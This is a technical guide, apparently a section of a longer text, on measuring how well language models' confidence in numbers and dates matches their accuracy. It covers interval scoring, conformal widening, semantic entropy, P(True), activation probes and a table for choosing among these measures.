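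### Checking an interval's coverage

Coverage is the share of questions for which the true value lies inside the interval. Of 200 90% intervals for questions with known answers, about 180 should contain the true value. Chance alone would rarely move that number below 172 or above 188, so a count of 130 would mean the intervals are far too narrow.

Coverage alone is easy to game, since an interval from zero to infinity always contains the height of a mountain. The Winkler interval score therefore counts width as well:

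score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the true value

α is the allowed share of misses, so 2/α is 20 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. Lower scores are better. If the true year is 1631, the interval 1630–1632 scores 2 and 1621–1641 scores 20. If the true year is 1635, the narrow interval scores 2 + 20 × 3 = 62 and the wide one still scores 20. With misses of this size, the narrow interval has the better average score if it misses less than 30% of the time.

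For quantities, the score should use the logarithms of the numbers, because otherwise a few questions about populations in the millions would outweigh all the questions about the number of ships in a fleet.

### Intervals that models state

The simplest way to get an interval is to ask the model for one, but these intervals are usually too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on estimation questions from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten, here 10¹³. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the correct power only 65% of the time.

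Asking for more certainty hardly changed coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals had 63% coverage when it was prompted for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if each answer were based on only a random slice of its own distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even an interval that spans the whole slice will have about 65% coverage. Under this assumption, they prove that a user can recover the full interval by asking many times. For a 90% interval, the user takes the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. They did not test this method in their experiments.

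They tried building the interval from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. They had the model answer with only the exponent, then added exponents to the interval, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reached the target.

| Target | Coverage of stated interval | Coverage of interval from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

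The token probabilities thus gave a much better idea of the possible error than the intervals the model wrote out, partly because the new intervals were wider. The new intervals had a worse interval score than the stated ones at the 90% target (33.3 against 27.9), but better scores at 95% and 99%.

Newer and larger models also state intervals that are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Depending on the model, the 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but more reasoning did not consistently help. These questions are harder than recalling a published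 figure, because Hobor and colleagues chose unpublished statistics and calculated them from raw data.

Coverage was higher on *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test with 1,000 forecasting questions, such as how large the silver shortage would be in 2025. Models could search a collection of news articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the true value 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer generations did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since may have improved further. More reasoning helped some models, raising the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but it didn't help GPT-5.1.

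Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage for GPT-5.4's intervals was 68% when the prompt did not mention a confidence level and 75% when it asked for 90%, so a prompt that asks for an interval should name a confidence level. Coverage also fell as the numbers grew. Most models exceeded 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% when it was over 100,000, so a coverage figure from small counts can't be applied to populations.

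Wide ranges can also miss the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals, yet most models' ranges contained the true value only about 14% of the time, less often than random ranges did.

### Widening the intervals

Conformal prediction corrects intervals using questions with known answers. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, the user records how far each true value lies outside its interval, counting values inside as negative, and sorts these distances. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the user takes the 90th smallest distance and moves both ends of every new interval outward by that amount. If the distance is four years, 1630–1632 becomes 1626–1636. The adjusted intervals then have at least 90% coverage on average,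 provided the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. In Epstein and colleagues' tests, this brought every model's coverage close to the target and, at the 99% level, cut the interval score by more than half.

Adding a fixed distance makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the stated interval and found the value q that 95% of these ratios stay below. The corrected interval is

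estimate ± q × (upper limit − lower limit)

They found that q was usually between 2 and 5 and concluded that the intervals had to be two to five times as wide. By this formula, they would actually have to be four to ten times as wide, because q multiplies the full width on each side, and q = 0.5 would leave a symmetric interval unchanged. At q = 2, a stated range of 30% to 40% becomes 15% to 55%. Such a range may reflect the uncertainty accurately, but it gives very little information.

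These studies tested only estimates and forecasts, so stated intervals for dates of past events could be better or worse. A user would have to measure their coverage separately.

### Reading the spread before the model writes a digit

Sampling a number many times is slow, and reading its distribution from token probabilities takes several steps for each candidate. With an open-weight model, a probe may be faster. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the distribution of a number before the model had written any of it.

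The researchers gave Llama 2 7B series of 3 to 40 numbers and had it continue each series 100 times. The model writes numbers one digit at a time. The probe received the activations from the last eight layers at the comma after the final number. One part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude and another predicted the number divided by that power of ten, so 4,370 became 10³ and 4.37. Without this split, the largest numbers would have dominated the training.

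The order of magnitude was right more than 90% of the time. This is surprising because the model writes digit by digit, so the text doesn't show how long a number is until the number ends. When all the values lay between −1 and 1, the probe's estimate of the median had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series.

For the spread, Piskorz and colleagues trained the probe to predict seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The penalty for a predicted quantile q at level τ, when the model's answer is y, is

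τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

At τ = 0.95, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large for an answer above q as for one below it, so the average penalty is lowest when 5% of the answers lie above q. The resulting 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's answers. On real series, such as numbers of births or airline passengers, that share fell to 82% if the probe had not been trained on that kind of series, and to 68% if it had been trained only on artificial series.

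These percentages measure how well the probe predicts Llama's answers, not how often the intervals contain the true next value. When Piskorz and colleagues compared the predictions with the true values, the probe's error (0.0562) was almost the same as that of the model's average answer (0.0555). The probe can replace asking the model 20 to 25 times, with less computation, but it reproduces the model's mistakes.

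Nobody seems to have tried this with recalled dates. Continuing a series is a different task because all the evidence for the next number is in the prompt.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Repeated answers don't require logprobs or activations, so they work with any model. They also reflect uncertainty that arises during the model's reasoning, which the probability of the final number does not include.

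The simplest score is the share of answers that agree. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, summarises the whole spread. The user collects about ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share or total probability of each group. If all ten answers give 1631, the entropy is 0. If six give 1631, three give 1632 and one gives 1630, it is 0.90.

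Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, biology, search queries and arithmetic with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as adding up their probabilities, so a user without logprobs loses little.

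In one of their failures, the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The grouping step treated these as different answers and flagged a correct response as unreliable. A short program like the one for grading answers can replace the language model that normally does the grouping, and it avoids this error.

A second weakness, which matters more for numbers, is that entropy ignores the distance between answers. Six answers of 1631, three of 1632 and one of 1630 have the same entropy as six of 1631, three of 1066 and one of 1966. The median and range of repeated answers are therefore worth checking as well.

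Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and they say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

Semantic entropy has not always done better in later tests. On short trivia answers, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that it had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B. The plain entropy of the token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.94 and 0.84, and required only one answer. Farquhar and colleagues had used full-sentence answers, which a model can word in many ways. A bare year can be worded in far fewer ways, so generating and grouping several answers may not be worth the extra computation.

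*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming. Deg and EigV, which score how similar repeated answers are, performed best overall. Results depended strongly on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

### Asking the model whether its answer is right

Another option is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. The user then reads the probabilities of the next token and computes

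P(True) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. It takes one short extra request and measures confidence from a single token, so it avoids the problems with digits and number endings. If a model returns no logprobs, users can prompt it to write its confidence as text, such as "80%".

Both kinds of self-assessment can give inconsistent probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suspect that just reading a claim makes a model more likely to accept it, especially when it has learned little about the subject.

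They correct this by having the model assess several rival answers separately and dividing each score by the total. In the example, 0.60 becomes 0.60/1.20 = 0.50. If the total is below 1, the scores stay as they are, because the list may lack the right answer. For general questions, the method needs a language model to check which answers conflict. When the answers are years, this check is unnecessary as long as the question has only one right year and the user writes every candidate in the same form.

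Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared these measures on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, where about a third of the answers are dates. They limited methods that need repeated requests to ten.

| Measure | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
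| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Confidence stated with a list of guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| P(True) divided by the total for rival answers | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| Average of the divided P(True) and the agreement | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

The sequence probability, which needs no extra model calls, ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other measure for both models. Its calibration was weak, at least for GPT-4.1, but a correction curve can improve it. SimpleQA's questions were selected to be hard, which probably raises all the ECEs for GPT-4.1 but can't explain the differences between the measures.

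The combined score in the last row had the lowest ECE and almost the same AUROC, but it took about ten times as much computation. On easier trivia questions with four small open models, it also had the highest AUROC, above that of the sequence probability.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried a version of the combined score that works without logprobs. Its AUROC was only 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini. Simple agreement between repeated answers, which doesn't need logprobs either, ranked the answers better.

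P(True) scores can also bunch at the very top of the scale, which leaves a user no way to accept only the safest answers. With a small Qwen model, this meant that even the strictest possible cutoff let through 24% of the wrong answers.

A model's stated confidence has the same weakness relative to its token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested four models on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. In a separate step, each model rated its answer on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. A fair comparison has to use token probabilities from the prompt that produced the answer, since Kim and Kang found those from other prompts far less informative.

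The ratings and the token probabilities had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, so they often disagree. Each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other. A low rating is therefore a reason to check a year even when its token probability is high, though the study did not test whether combining the two measures predicts correctness better.

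### Probes for false names and dates

The probes by Piskorz and colleagues predict what a model will write. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to predict whether what it has written is false. Llama and other open models wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations, and Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and marked each item as supported or not. The probe then learned to predict these labels from the activations h at each token:

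score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the only things it learns, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Platt scaling.

An item's score is the highest score among its tokens. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. A probe that had to flag every token in the phrase would learn to flag "born" and "in" as well.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for both semantic entropy and plain token entropy. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. On short trivia answers, the lead over token entropy was smaller (0.95 against 0.84), and for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the simple probe did slightly worse than token entropy.

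With an AUROC of 0.87, the simple probe still makes many errors. At a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of correct items, it detects 65% of the false ones. In a long text with 1,000 dates, 100 of them wrong, it would flag 65 wrong dates and 90 correct ones. That could save a fact-checker a lot of work, but it isn't accurate enough to justify deleting dates automatically. When Obeso and colleagues had a model stop and decline to answer whenever the score rose too high, the model gave meaningfully fewer false answers but lost about half of the correct ones.

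The labels limit how accurate the probe can be. In a check with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. The probe is also designed to detect invented items, but many false statements link real items incorrectly. A wrong year is usually a real year attached to the wrong event, and the results don't report the probe's performance on dates separately.

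Other studies are less favourable to probes. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe averaged an AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy's, and did worse on questions unlike its training data. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations just before the answer predicted correctness no better than token probabilities (0.59 against 0.62). Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled responses, including long ones, and found that training on short answers alone gave clearly worse results on long texts. The training data may therefore explain part of the difference between the studies' results.

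Their probes also worked on text written by other models, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. So a user can check the output of a commercial model, whose activations are hidden, by running it through an open model with a trained probe.

### Choosing a measure

The resources listed in this table do not include the questions with checked answers that every measure needs before anyone can read its scores as probabilities of being correct.

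| Situation | Measure | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a bare number without reasoning | Answer probability | Logprobs | One answer |
| A close answer is good enough | Median and interval, with tested coverage | Logprobs or text | One answer with full probabilities, otherwise about 20 |
| The model reasons first or returns no logprobs | Agreement between repeated answers | Text | About ten answers |
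| There is no budget for repeated answers and no logprobs | Stated confidence, after correction | Text | One short request |
| Calibration matters more than cost | P(True) divided by the total for rival answers, averaged with agreement | Logprobs | About ten requests |
| A long text contains many dates | Activation probe | Activations of any open model | Expensive training, then very little |
| Many websites may repeat the same error | A source outside the model | None | One search |
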